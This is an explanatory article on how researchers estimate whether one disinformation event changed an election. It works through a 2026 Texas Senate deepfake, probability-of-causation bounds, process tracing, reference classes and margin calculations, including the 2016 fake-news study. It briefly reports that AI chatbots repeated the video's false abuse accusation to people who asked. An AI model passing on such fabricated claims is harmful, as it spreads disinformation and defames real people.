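# Whether One Disinformation Event Changed a Single Political Outcome: Methods and Limits

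## What it means for a disinformation event to change an outcome

A disinformation event is one identifiable release of deliberately false or covertly sourced material, such as a forged document or a fake video. It may stand alone or be part of an influence operation, which is an organised and usually covert effort to shape what people think or do. Such an event changed the outcome of an election or referendum if a different candidate or side would have won without it. Each vote happens only once, so nobody can observe what the result would have been without the event. Researchers have to estimate this indirectly, and they use methods that address different questions, which people easily confuse.

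The 2026 United States Senate race in Texas is a recent example. On 20 October, the day after early voting began, an account on the social network X posted a video in which a man falsely said that the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, had sexually assaulted him in 2012 at a San Antonio middle school where Talarico taught at the time. The account used the name of a real former pupil, who told a reporter for Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) the next day that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and other independent researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked operation known for staged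 videos and invented stories.

Two weeks later Talarico beat the Republican, Ken Paxton. He was the first Democrat to win a Senate election in Texas since 1988 (Cobler, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*, 2026), in a state that Donald Trump had carried by nearly 14 points in 2024. Elliott wrote in *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race* (2026) that Talarico "cruised to victory". The exact margin over the runner-up becomes official only when the results are certified, weeks after the vote (DeGuzman, *Here's how Texas elections get certified, making results official*, 2026).

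### Four claims that need separate evidence

Anyone who says that a Russian deepfake swung an election is making four claims at once:

1. The operation took place, and investigators have attributed it to the right people.
2. The material reached voters.
3. It changed some votes, counting decisions to stay at home.
4. It changed who won.

For Texas, the evidence on authorship is good, but stronger on some points than others. The accusation was almost certainly invented, given the former pupil's denial. AI very likely produced the video. Lead Stories ran the post's two clips through a commercial detection tool, which scored them at 99.1% and 99.8%, and Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, also judged it likely. The link to Storm-1516 is more circumstantial. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told the Associated Press that he had found accounts sharing the new material that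 had earlier shared Storm-1516's, and he called the same network the likely source (*Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people*, MPR News, 2026). However, an imitator could copy the style, and accounts of this kind can pass on material from more than one producer. Russia has previously denied interfering in American elections.

Correct attribution matters for the claim that Russia changed the result, but not for the claim that the video did, because a voter who believed the accusation would have reacted the same way whoever made it. Even proof that Russia was responsible would not show whether anyone in Texas had watched the video.

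The figure of 850,000 is only a rough measure of the video's reach. It includes viewers anywhere, even those who scrolled past. It also omits some exposure, since copies of the video were still online a week after it appeared, some with hundreds of shares, and AI chatbots had repeated the accusation to people who asked about it. Texans cast more than 7.7 million votes before Election Day, and the video could not sway anyone who voted before seeing it. The relevant number is how many Texans encountered the accusation before voting and were open to changing their minds, which view counts don't show.

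Even if the number were available, it would not give the number of changed votes. A committed Paxton supporter could believe all of it and still vote as planned. A wavering Democrat might stay at home. Somebody else might recognise a smear and turn out for Talarico out of anger. His campaign encouraged that reading when a spokesperson said that powerful people "can't beat James Talarico with the truth" and were slandering him instead.

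The video also circulated alongside many other messages about the race. Advertising had passed $500 million, according to *Live Texas election results* (Mahajan, 2026). *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* (Tuquero, 2026) describes AI-generated advertisements attacking Talarico that a conservative nonprofit released in June. Earlier in October, a separate false rumour about a hospital had spread with the help of 605 copied or near-identical posts, according to *MAGA X Accounts Accused of 'Manufacturing' James Talarico's Hospital Scandal* (IBTimes UK, 2026). Ballots don't show which of these, if any, influenced the voter.

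Finally, a disinformation event can change votes without changing the winner, depending on the margin. In 2018, the Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost a Texas Senate race by roughly 220,000 votes. A shift just enough to reverse that result would not have changed the winner of a race with a much larger margin.

If the video changed the winner, it must have changed votes, and if it changed votes, it must have reached someone, perhaps indirectly through a friend or a news report. But a video can reach people without changing votes, and it can change votes without changing the winner. Evidence of a large audience is not evidence of persuasion, though commentators often quote view counts as if it were.

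### What Talarico's victory rules out

The video targeted Talarico and failed to elect Paxton, but it may still have had an effect. Its effect on the margin is *m*₁ − *m*₀, where *m*₁ is Talarico's actual margin over Paxton and *m*₀ is the margin he would have had without the video. Talarico won, so *m*₁ is positive, but there are still four possibilities for *m*₀.

| Margin without the video | Effect of the video | Winner changed? |
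|---|---|---|
| Larger than the actual margin | Cost Talarico votes, but too few to beat him | No |
| Equal to the actual margin | No net effect | No |
| Smaller than the actual margin, but still positive | Backfired, gaining him votes he did not need | No |
| Negative | Backfired and elected him | Yes |

The second row can be true even if the video changed some people's votes. If it drove 5,000 people away from Talarico and brought 5,000 others to him, the margin stayed the same.

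Some evidence helps show which row is true. Polls taken before 20 October are informative about *m*₀ because the video cannot have influenced them, and Talarico had led the polling average for months, as Birenbaum and Guo reported in *James Talarico leads Ken Paxton in early Texas Senate returns* (2026). On the day Talarico won, another Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, unseated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott (Vasquez, *Texas election results*, 2026), and the video was not about her. Both facts suggest that Talarico would have won anyway, which makes the last row improbable. They do very little to separate the other three rows, because polls have errors of several points and the effect of one video could easily be smaller than that. So we can be fairly confident that the video did not change the winner in Texas, but we have almost no idea whether it lost Talarico votes, gained him votes or did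 neither.

If Talarico had lost narrowly, many people would have thought the video was the reason. But its audience would have been the same, and the evidence that it persuaded anyone would have been no stronger.

### The counterfactual

The quantity *m*₀ is counterfactual because it describes what would have happened without the event. Statisticians give each case two potential responses, one if the cause is present and one if it is absent. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2016), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, use the example of Ann, who takes an aspirin for a headache and feels better within half an hour. Her response is *R*₁ with aspirin and *R*₀ without it, where 1 means she recovers and 0 means she does not. Ann took the aspirin and recovered, so *R*₁ = 1. The aspirin cured her only if *R*₀ = 0, meaning the headache would have persisted without it.

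Nobody can observe *R*₀, because Ann cannot both take the aspirin and not take it for the same headache. The number of the 850,000 viewers who lived in Texas is also unknown, but it is a fact about the actual world that X might be able to supply. Even perfect records of who saw the video and how each of them voted would cover only the world in which somebody released it.

The meaning of "without the event" is also unclear. Storm-1516 might never have made the video, or X might have removed it within minutes. The operation might also have released a different video about the same candidate instead; it had made much the same accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president. Each alternative could have produced a different margin. Someone judging X's conduct would compare the actual result with the result under early removal, while someone judging the operation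 would compare it with the result had the operation not existed. They could reach different answers while agreeing on every fact.

Dawid and colleagues show that choosing what to compare the actual world with can be a matter of policy as well as science. When American authorities sued tobacco companies over the cost of treating smokers, the companies could argue that smokers die early and so save the health services money. Courts have usually refused to hear that defence. They compare the actual world with an imaginary one in which people smoke less and are healthier but live just as long.

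A cause in this sense does not have to be the only one, or the largest. Paxton had beaten the sitting senator, John Cornyn, in the Republican primary, and party leaders had warned that nominating him could endanger the seat. If Cornyn would have held it, then Paxton's nomination changed the outcome, but several other things might have changed it too, each of them necessary given the rest. In a very close election, a rainstorm, a bad debate and a forged letter could all have changed the result. Other influences on a race, however many, therefore make the effect of a disinformation event hard to isolate, but they do not rule out that it changed the outcome.

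### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Dawid and colleagues distinguish questions about the effects of causes, such as whether taking an aspirin will help Ann, from questions about the causes of effects, such as whether the aspirin she took helped. They trace the distinction to John Stuart Mill, who observed in 1843 that the effects of causes are generally much easier to study.

A trial can answer Ann's question about the future. Suppose that 30% of patients who take aspirin recover within half an hour, against 12% of those who do not. If Ann resembles the patients in the trial, taking the pill raises her chance of recovery from 12% to 30%, which is a good reason to take it. Her question about the past is harder because some of the patients who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered anyway, and the trial cannot show whether Ann is one of them. Even good data can only bound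 the probability that the aspirin cured her.

The same gap appears in litigation. Dawid and colleagues discuss benfluorex, a diabetes drug that French authorities withdrew after studies linked it to heart valve disease. In one of those studies, the odds of having taken the drug were about 17 times as high among patients with the disease as among comparable people without it, after adjustment for other factors. This is strong evidence that the drug can cause the disease, but a woman who sues the manufacturer needs to know whether it caused hers.

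In elections, one question about the effects of causes is how much a fabricated accusation of abuse, released in the last two weeks of a campaign, changes the target's margin on average. Researchers can at least gather evidence on that by showing such material to some volunteers and not to others, or by comparing many races, but they first have to decide which events are similar enough to group together. The Media Forensics Hub, a research group at Clemson, tracked at least 52 narratives that it attributed to Storm-1516 between August 2023 and early October 2024, as PolitiFact reported. The operation's stories in 2024 ranged from an invented hit-and-run involving Kamala Harris to the accusation against Walz, which came after that count had ended and closely resembles the Texas video. An average over all 52 would be of little use for Texas, and an average over near-identical cases would rest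 on hardly any. Ann is plausibly comparable to the patients in a trial, but it is much less clear which past elections are comparable to the Texas race of 2026.

Even knowing the average effect of these videos exactly would not show whether one of them changed the winner of a particular election. Suppose the videos reduce their targets' margins by one percentage point on average. Every target might lose one point, or nine in ten might lose nothing and the tenth lose ten. If each target would otherwise have won by three points, the videos never change the winner in the first case but change it in one race in ten in the second. The average is quite useful for deciding how much to spend on defending the next election, but a court deciding whether to annul the last one needs to know the effect in that election.

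### Why a rerun does not repeat an election

A country cannot settle whether interference changed an election by voting again without it, because the second vote is a new event. Romania held such a vote in 2025, after its constitutional court annulled the previous year's presidential election. Similarly, if Ann goes without aspirin the next time her head hurts, she learns something about that headache but nothing certain about the earlier one.

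Rerunning an election cannot show how the original vote would have gone without the disinformation, because voters remember what happened. Suppose Talarico had lost and a court had ordered a new vote. By then many Texans would have learned that the video was fake, and some would have first heard of it through the court case. They would also know the first result, which might lead people who had stayed at home to vote. The parties might have changed their candidates or their message, and there would have been weeks of other news, including publicity about the scandal and the annulment. To reproduce the counterfactual, a rerun would have to take the same electorate back to 19 October and keep the video from appearing.

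A new vote is close to useless for measuring whether the video changed the first result, though it may still be a fair remedy for a corrupted election. If Talarico had won the rerun, the video might have caused his first loss, or he might have gained sympathy as its victim. If he had lost again, the video might never have mattered, or voters might have still believed the accusation, or they might have resented having to vote again.

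## The probability that one event caused one outcome

Suppose someone publishes a forged letter smearing a candidate, Smith, in the last week of a campaign, and the other candidate, Jones, wins. The probability of causation is the chance that Jones would have lost without the letter, given that the letter appeared and Jones won. In the notation of Ann's headache, with *R* = 1 now standing for a Jones victory, it is the probability that *R*₀ = 0 given that *R*₁ = 1. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) connects this to the "but for" test that courts use, which here is whether Jones would have lost but for the letter.

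A high probability of causation does not imply a large effect. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, give the example of a 20-year-old man who takes a particular Covid-19 vaccine and has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of developing myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, within four weeks. If he does develop it, the probability that the vaccine caused it is at least 97%, because the condition is much rarer without the vaccine. Similarly, a smear against an opponent could barely improve a hopeless candidate's chances and still almost certainly be the cause if that candidate wins.

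### Why perfect experiments leave a range

Let *p*₁ be the chance that Jones wins if the letter appears, and *p*₀ the chance if it does not. Imagine an experiment, impossible in practice, in which a coin toss decides whether the letter appears in each of thousands of similar elections. Suppose it gives *p*₁ = 0.55 and *p*₀ = 0.45. The coin toss removes confounding, the distortion that arises when the factors that lead people to release a letter also affect who wins.

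Each election in the experiment belongs to one of four types, depending on who would win with the letter and who would win without it. The experiment cannot reveal every election's type, because each election takes place either with the letter or without it. The table shows three mixtures of types, per 100 elections, that fit the results.

| Type of election | No backfire | Some backfire | Most backfire |
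|---|---|---|---|
| Jones wins either way | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| Jones wins only with the letter | 10 | 30 | 55 |
| Jones wins only without the letter | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Jones loses either way | 45 | 25 | 0 |
| **Jones's wins if the letter appears** | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| **Jones's wins if it does not** | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| **Probability of causation** | 10/55 = 18% | 30/55 = 55% | 55/55 = 100% |

The researcher would see 55 wins in every 100 elections with the letter and 45 in every 100 without it, whichever mixture was true. Running more elections would make those two numbers more precise but would not show which mixture was true.

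The limits follow from arithmetic. Let *b* be the share of elections that Jones wins only with the letter. Jones wins 55% of elections with the letter, so the share that Jones wins either way is 0.55 − *b*. Jones wins 45% without it, so the share that Jones wins only without the letter is 0.45 − (0.55 − *b*), or *b* − 0.10. Neither share can be negative, which means that *b* lies between 0.10 and 0.55. Dividing by the 0.55 of elections that Jones wins with the letter gives a probability of causation between 18% and 100%. For any *p*₁ and *p*₀, without confounding, the same steps give:

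max(0, 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − *p*₀)/*p*₁)

In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) credit this result to the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland, who published it in 1989.

The lower bound passes 50% once the event more than doubles the winner's chances, which matters to civil courts because they ask whether something is more likely than not. The probability that the event caused the win can also exceed 50% when the event falls short of doubling those chances, although people sometimes assume it can't. For example, the forged letter raises Jones's chances by less than a quarter, but it could still be responsible for every victory that follows it.

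The upper bound falls below 100% only when *p*₁ and *p*₀ add up to more than 1, as they do for a strong favourite. If the letter raises a favourite's chances from 90% to 95%, the probability that it caused the win is between 5% and 11%, which is narrow enough to be useful. In practice *p*₁ and *p*₀ would be estimates, so the ends of the interval would also be uncertain, as Dawid and colleagues point out.

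### Assuming that the smear never backfires

The three columns of the table differ in how often the letter makes Jones lose an election that Jones would otherwise have won. If we assume that this never happens, an assumption statisticians call monotonicity, only the "no backfire" column remains, and the probability of causation is exactly 18%.

The assumption concerns who wins, not how each voter reacts. It still holds if some voters turn against Jones in disgust at the letter, as long as there are never enough of them to reverse a result. It fails if a backlash sometimes saves Smith from defeat, whether because the public discovers the forgery before the vote and blames Jones, because the attack wins Smith sympathy, or because it gets Smith's angry supporters to the polls. This is most likely in close races, where a small backlash is enough. Talarico's campaign tried to turn the Texas video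 to its own advantage through this kind of backlash.

With *p*₁ and *p*₀ fixed, the letter is more likely to have elected Jones if it can also backfire. The letter gains Jones a net 10 elections in every 100, so if it loses Jones 20, it must win Jones 30. Assuming no backfire therefore gives the lowest probability that the data allow, 18%, and doubting that assumption is a reason to raise the estimate.

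Researchers disagree about how often the assumption is justified. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes it as natural and reasonable in a wide range of empirical studies. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022), in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators*, are more cautious. The assumption concerns how the two potential outcomes in the same case are related, which data do not normally show, so it needs support from other knowledge. It seems hard to justify for campaign smears, because the target has every reason to provoke a backlash. Data can still refute it. If forged letters lowered the beneficiary's chances in an identifiable group of elections, such as those in countries with a strong fact-checking press, then the letters must have made the beneficiary lose some elections it would otherwise have won.

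Watson and Beckers raise a different difficulty, that chance may play a real part in who wins. If even a complete description of the race would leave the winner open, the strict no-backfire assumption requires that, for every such description, either the letter guarantees a Jones victory or Jones cannot win without it. Few close elections are like that. Watson and Beckers propose a weaker condition, that the letter never lowers Jones's *chance* of winning. With *p*₁ = 0.55 and *p*₀ = 0.45, their formula gives a range of 18% to 59%. If there are no hidden differences between the elections, so that chance alone explains why some go one way and some the other, the answer is 1 − *p*₀, or 55%. Without any such condition, the original bounds of 18% and 100% still apply. The choice between "never costs Jones an election" and "never lowers Jones's chances" can therefore move the top of the range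 by 41 percentage points, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

### Looking for evidence at each step

If data on many elections leave such a wide range, it makes sense to study the one election more closely. Political scientists call this process tracing, which means looking within a single case for evidence of the steps that connect a supposed cause to a result. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, describes it as combining generalisations the analyst already has with specific observations from the case. A 2019 draft of *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* illustrates the idea with a campaign that informs citizens about corruption. The steps to check are whether the message arrived, whether people understood and believed it, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether politicians then behaved differently too.

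Process tracers classify evidence by how much it could prove. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, so failure is damaging, but success proves little. For example, the letter must have appeared before the polls closed to have affected the result, but thousands of other things also happened before then. Passing a smoking-gun test is strong evidence for an explanation, while failing it means little. A private poll showing that Smith's support collapsed only among readers of the letter would come close to this kind of evidence.

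Dawid, Humphreys and Musio calculated how much confirming each step between a cause and a result strengthens the case that one led to the other. They assumed more favorable conditions than any real investigator has. In their model, the cause affects the result only through a single chain of steps, there is no confounding, and researchers know exactly how each step affects the probability of the next.

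In their example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds. For a child who took it and is healthy, the probability of causation is between 50% and 100%. If researchers divide the process into an unlimited number of similar steps and confirm that every one took place, the range narrows only to between 58% and 100%. For the forged letter, the same calculation raises the lower bound from 18% to about 32%.

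A different kind of chain gives a stronger result. Suppose that a prescription is the only way to get the medicine, and that taking it cures any child who would otherwise be ill. Then, if there is evidence that the child took the medicine, the probability that the prescription caused the recovery is exactly two thirds. Positive evidence about the steps cannot raise the lower bound above 1 − *p*₀, which is two thirds here and 55% for the letter. If Jones had a better than even chance of winning without the letter, confirming the steps cannot establish that the letter was more likely than not the cause.

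Confirming that two steps happened does not show that one caused the other. A voter who saw the letter, believed it and voted for Jones may have disliked Smith for years. Dividing the process into more steps helps a little, because it strengthens the evidence that each step caused the next, but it also adds points where the causal chain could have failed. With five equal steps in the medicine example, the probability that each step caused the next is at least 89%, and multiplying the five probabilities gives a lower bound of only 56% for the whole chain.

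Evidence that a step did *not* happen can be much stronger than evidence that it did. *Process tracing*, a guide to the CausalQueries software for building causal models, gives the example of a chain of four links in which no step can prevent the next and each raises the chance of the next by a third. Before the three intermediate steps are checked, the probability that the first event caused the last is 2.4%. Confirming all three steps raises it to 6.2%, while finding that any one of them did not happen reduces it to zero.

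A missing step rules out the event as the cause only if every route from the event to the result passes through that step, and if the step's absence did not itself help the winner. A letter on a website that nobody visited before the polls closed did not elect Jones. Evidence that few people believed the letter is much weaker, because Smith might still have spent the last week of the campaign answering questions about it. The model excludes such side routes, but real campaigns have many of them.

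An investigator may learn more from the background to the race than from the steps between the event and the outcome. Another model in the same guide considers whether low inequality caused a country to become democratic, possibly through popular mobilisation. The probability starts at 44%. Learning whether the mobilisation took place moves it to 39% or 48%, depending on the answer, while learning whether there was international pressure for democracy, a rival cause, moves it to 34% or 62%. These figures come from the model's default settings, not a real country, but they illustrate a more general point. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio prove that facts about what kind of case it was can in principle raise the probability of causation to 100%, while facts about intermediate steps generally cannot. Someone investigating the letter might therefore learn more by finding out whether Smith was already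 losing support in the polls before it appeared than by counting more of its readers. The final margin also helps to show what kind of race it was.

### Which elections are comparable

So far *p*₁ and *p*₀ have come from an imaginary experiment. In practice, an analyst has to estimate them from other elections, and must first decide which ones are comparable. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) examines the general difficulty that we can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

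The answer for Jones could depend heavily on this choice. Suppose a forged letter adds five percentage points to the beneficiary's chances of winning in every class of elections.

| Jones's election as a member of | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races in seats that Jones's party always holds | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% to 11% |
| Races with no sitting member | 0.50 | 0.55 | 9% to 91% |
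| Races in which the beneficiary trailed badly a month earlier | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% to 100% |

These figures are invented, but one election could easily belong to all three classes. Jones might be defending a safe seat after the sitting member retired, and trailing badly because of a scandal. The obvious remedy is to use only races that share all these features, but there may be no others.

Dawid and colleagues give three conditions for a suitable class of races. First, the analyst must have no reason to expect Jones's race to respond differently from the others, with or without the letter. Second, the analyst must know enough background facts that the letter's appearance in Jones's race reveals nothing more about how that race would have gone. Third, the races in the class that had letters must have been similar to those that didn't before any letters appeared. Adding background facts makes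 these conditions more believable but leaves fewer races in the class.

The last condition is a particular problem because operators choose their targets. Musio and Dawid give an example with two kinds of case. In the first kind, exposure raises the chance of the result from 20% to 80%, and in the second it lowers the chance from 80% to 20%. Most of the exposed cases are of the first kind, and most of the unexposed cases are of the second. An analyst who pools the two kinds finds the result in 68% of both exposed and unexposed cases, and concludes that the probability of causation is at most 47%, when the correct range is 71% to 100%. An influence operation that concentrates on races where it expects a smear to work would produce the same pattern, and a simple comparison of targeted and untargeted races would then make the operation look harmless.

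Some scholars think a population is unnecessary. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, treat a probability as the degree of belief that the available information justifies, which can apply to an event that happens only once. They recommend comparing specific explanations with each other, instead of comparing "the letter decided the race" with "it did not". Suppose an analyst initially considers the letter and a recession equally likely to have decided the race, and rules out everything else. The analyst then learns that Smith's lead disappeared within two days of the letter's release. If that is four times as likely under the letter explanation as under the recession explanation, the odds become four to one in favor of the letter, and its probability rises from 50% to 80%.

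This is a sensible way to organise an argument, but it doesn't solve the problem. The figure of four presumably comes from experience of how polls move in other elections, so the analyst must still decide which elections count. Hájek argues that the difficulty affects subjective and logical interpretations of probability as well as those based on frequencies. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from a related problem that arises when statistical or machine-learning models make predictions in bulk. Their resolution is for predictions in bulk, whereas a disputed election is an individual case.

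Researchers also disagree about whether to give a single figure at all. A referee told Dawid, Musio and Fienberg that Bayesian decision theory required one, since a person without definite probabilities can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. They replied that this argument covers only bets that somebody can eventually settle, and nobody can settle a bet on what would have happened without the event. Any single figure would also depend on prior assumptions that no amount of data could correct. They raise the possibility that the probability of causation has only bounds, and no exact value.

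Writing down a model is still useful because any claim that the letter swung the election assumes some value of *p*₀ and some view about backfire, and readers can't inspect these assumptions unless they are stated. If two analysts put the probability that the letter changed the result at 8% and 80% and show their working, they may find that they agree about the power of forged letters but disagree about whether the seat was safe, which old results and early polls can help to settle. Fairfield and Charman see this as one of the main benefits of explicit numbers, although they concede that choosing the numbers involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness". Stated assumptions can still be wrong, and an interval calculated to the nearest percentage point can look more scientific than it is.

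An analyst can limit that risk by reporting the bounds for every class of elections that seems defensible. If the upper bound is below 50% in every class, the letter probably did not change the winner, and the choice of class hardly matters. If the bounds run from 5% in one class to 100% in another, any confident conclusion depends on the analyst's assumptions.

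## Comparing the votes moved with the winning margin

An analyst can rule out many disinformation events as the deciding factor without estimating their effects precisely. The official winning margin determines how many votes the event must have moved to change the winner. If that number is implausibly high, the event did not change the outcome.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose Jones beats Smith by 80,000 votes after the forged letter about Smith appears. A voter who switches from Smith to Jones takes a vote from one and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by two. A Smith supporter who stays at home moves it by only one, as does a habitual non-voter who turns out for Jones. If *s* is the net number of people who switched to Jones and *t* is Jones's net gain from changes in turnout, the letter changed the winner if

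2*s* + *t* > 80,000

If 4 million voters saw the letter and turnout stayed the same, about 40,000 of them, or 1%, must have switched from Smith to Jones. If the letter worked only by keeping Smith's supporters at home, it must have deterred 80,000, or 2% of those who saw it. These are net figures, so if the letter also drove 30,000 disgusted voters from Jones to Smith, 70,000 must have switched to Jones.

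Talarico, the target of the Texas video, won, so the video could have changed the winner only by helping him. KVIA's *Talarico’s early vote alone surpassed Paxton’s total in Texas Senate race* (2026) reports that in returns two days after the election, Talarico had 55% of the vote and Paxton had 43%, or 4,249,373 votes. That implies a margin of about 1.2 million votes. The table compares this margin with smaller ones, on the assumption that each of the 850,000 views in the first day came from a different Texas voter who had not yet voted.

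| Margin | Net switches needed | Share of 850,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million (Texas Senate, 2026) | 600,000 | 71% |
| 220,000 (Texas Senate, 2018) | 110,000 | 13% |
| 80,000 | 40,000 | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% |

The video would have elected Talarico only if about seven in ten viewers had switched to him because of it. The view count is only a rough guide, and a newsletter article, *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), gave a lower count of just over 500,000 by the day after the video appeared. On that count, even if every viewer had switched, it would not have been enough to elect him.

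Assuming a larger audience makes little difference. If 1% of the people who encountered the accusation switched to Talarico, 60 million Texas voters, about six times as many as voted, would have had to encounter it for it to decide the election. This is much stronger evidence than the polls provide that the video did not elect him.

With a margin of 10,000 votes, a net switch of only 0.6% of the same audience would have been enough to change the result. A margin that small would not rule out that the video decided the race, but it would not show that it did.

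### When the size of the effect is uncertain

For a close race, the analyst needs an estimate of the event's effect, and every estimate has a margin of error. Suppose a study finds that the forged letter moved the margin 0.3 percentage points towards Jones, with a standard error of 0.5 points. The standard error is how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth. A simple approach is to treat the true effect as normally distributed (a bell curve), centred on 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

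If Jones won by 1 point, the letter changed the winner only if its effect was larger than 1 point. That threshold is 1.4 standard errors above the estimate, so the probability that the letter changed the winner is about 8%. If Jones won by 0.2 points, the threshold is below the estimate and the probability is about 58%. A court using a more-likely-than-not standard would therefore have to find, from the same study, that the letter changed the winner if the margin was 0.2 points but not if it was 1 point.

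| Jones's margin, in points | Probability that the letter changed the winner (standard error 0.5) | The same, with a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2% |
| 1.0 | 8% | Below 0.1% |

A more precise study usually helps a lot, as the last column shows, but not when the margin equals the estimate. If Jones won by 0.3 points, the probability that the event changed the outcome stays at 50% however large the study is.

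Researchers would normally report that this study found no statistically significant effect, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.3 points and includes zero. In the race with a margin of 0.2 points, the same result is compatible with a better than even chance that the letter decided the outcome, although people often take a result like this to mean the letter did nothing.

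The 58% depends on two assumptions that an analyst should check. The first is that effects of all sizes were equally plausible before the study. If earlier research suggested that the effects of such letters cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, combining it with the new study would reduce the 58% to about 20%.

The second is that the study measured the effect in Jones's own race. If 0.3 is instead an average over many races, and true effects vary across races with a standard deviation of 1 point, the probability for the race with a 1-point margin rises from 8% to about 27%.

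The figures in the table are probabilities of causation. The experiment on thousands of elections gave only a range for this probability. Here the analyst gets a single number by using the size of the margin and assuming a distribution for the effect in this race. The number will be wrong if the assumed distribution is wrong.

### Fake news in the 2016 presidential election

After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, several commentators argued that he would have lost without fake news on social media. *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2017) calculated how persuasive the stories would have had to be for this to be true.

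Allcott and Gentzkow first estimated how many false stories people had seen. They collected 156 false stories from the last three months of the campaign, using two fact-checking sites and a list by the news outlet BuzzFeed. Facebook users had shared the pro-Trump stories 30.3 million times and the pro-Clinton ones 7.6 million times. About three weeks after the election, they surveyed 1,208 American adults online, showed each person 15 headlines, and asked whether they remembered seeing the news before the vote.

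Some of the headlines were placebos that the researchers had invented and never circulated. About 15.3% of people said they remembered the average fake story, but 14.1% said the same of the average placebo. Allcott and Gentzkow took the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as the share of adults who had seen a typical fake story and remembered it. Without the placebos, they would have overestimated exposure more than tenfold.

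The typical fake story in the survey was shared 386,000 times on Facebook. If exposure rises in proportion to shares, the average adult remembered an estimated 0.92 pro-Trump stories and 0.23 pro-Clinton stories, a difference of 0.69.

The other quantity they needed was the persuasion rate, the probability that one remembered story wins the vote of someone who would not otherwise have voted for Trump. They had no measurement of it, so they worked out its break-even value. By their calculation, Clinton would have won if Trump's margin had been smaller in every state by 0.51% of the voting-age population. About 27% of adults voted for Clinton, and each such person whom a story switched to Trump would move the margin by two. Another 48% stayed at home or chose someone else, and each of them would move it by one. Since 2 × 0.27 + 0.48 is almost exactly 1, the shift in the margin is roughly the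 number of stories per adult times the persuasion rate:

0.51% ≈ 0.69 × persuasion rate

Their full formula gives a persuasion rate of 0.73%. They compared this with a rate of about 0.02% for one television campaign advertisement, implied by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti's research on the 2004 and 2008 elections, so a fake story would have needed the effect of 36 advertisements. If each story had only the effect of one advertisement, all the stories together would have moved Trump's margin by about 0.014% of the voting-age population, or about 35,000 votes nationwide.

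These results are for all the stories combined, and the break-even rate for a single story is far higher. A typical story, which 1.2% of adults remembered, would have had to win over about 42% of the people who remembered it and were not already voting for Trump. A story with a million shares would have had to win over about 16%. The invented report that Pope Francis had endorsed Trump had slightly more than a million shares, so even one of the most successful fake stories of the campaign would have needed to be extraordinarily persuasive to decide the election alone.

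The comparison with 36 advertisements is less solid than it looks, for several reasons:

- **Exposure:** the confidence interval for the 1.2 points runs from below zero to 2.9. At the top of that range, a story would need the effect of about 15 advertisements. At the bottom, nobody remembered the stories at all.
- **Who saw the stories:** if Clinton's supporters saw fewer pro-Trump stories than other people did, as research on Facebook suggests, the figure rises to 66. If each Facebook share led 20 people to see the story, it falls to 13.
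- **The advertisements:** other studies imply persuasion rates of 0.2% and 0.8% for one advertisement. With the second of these, a fake story would have needed to be slightly *less* persuasive than an advertisement. Allcott and Gentzkow had reasons to prefer the lowest rate, among them that the 0.8% came from a survey of voting intentions within a week of the broadcasts, not from votes.

The break-even rate of 0.73% does not depend on the advertising research, so it is the better figure to remember. Nobody knew whether a fake story could reach that rate. A fake story that the Pope has endorsed a candidate would surprise people more than an ordinary advertisement, and might well persuade more of them. But the calculation may overstate the effect of fake stories, because it counts stories that people remembered but did not believe, and ignores the likelihood that a tenth fake story has less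 effect than the first.

In the version published that spring, Allcott and Gentzkow left out the figure of 36. They wrote that if fake news stories were about as persuasive as advertisements, they would have changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point, much less than Trump's margin in the decisive states. They also listed kinds of exposure their survey had missed, such as stories that people saw and forgot, and said they were not assessing whether fake news had decided the election.

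### Why a national average cannot settle a three-state result

Clinton received almost 2.9 million more votes than Trump nationally. She lost because electors choose the president, and nearly every state awards all its electors to the candidate who wins there. The margins below come from the Federal Election Commission's *Official 2016 Presidential General Election Results* (2017).

| State | Trump's margin | Share of votes cast | Switches needed to reverse it | Votes for Jill Stein |
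|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 0.22% | 5,353 | 51,463 |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 0.72% | 22,147 | 49,941 |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 0.76% | 11,375 | 31,072 |
| **Total** | **77,744** | | **38,875** | **132,476** |

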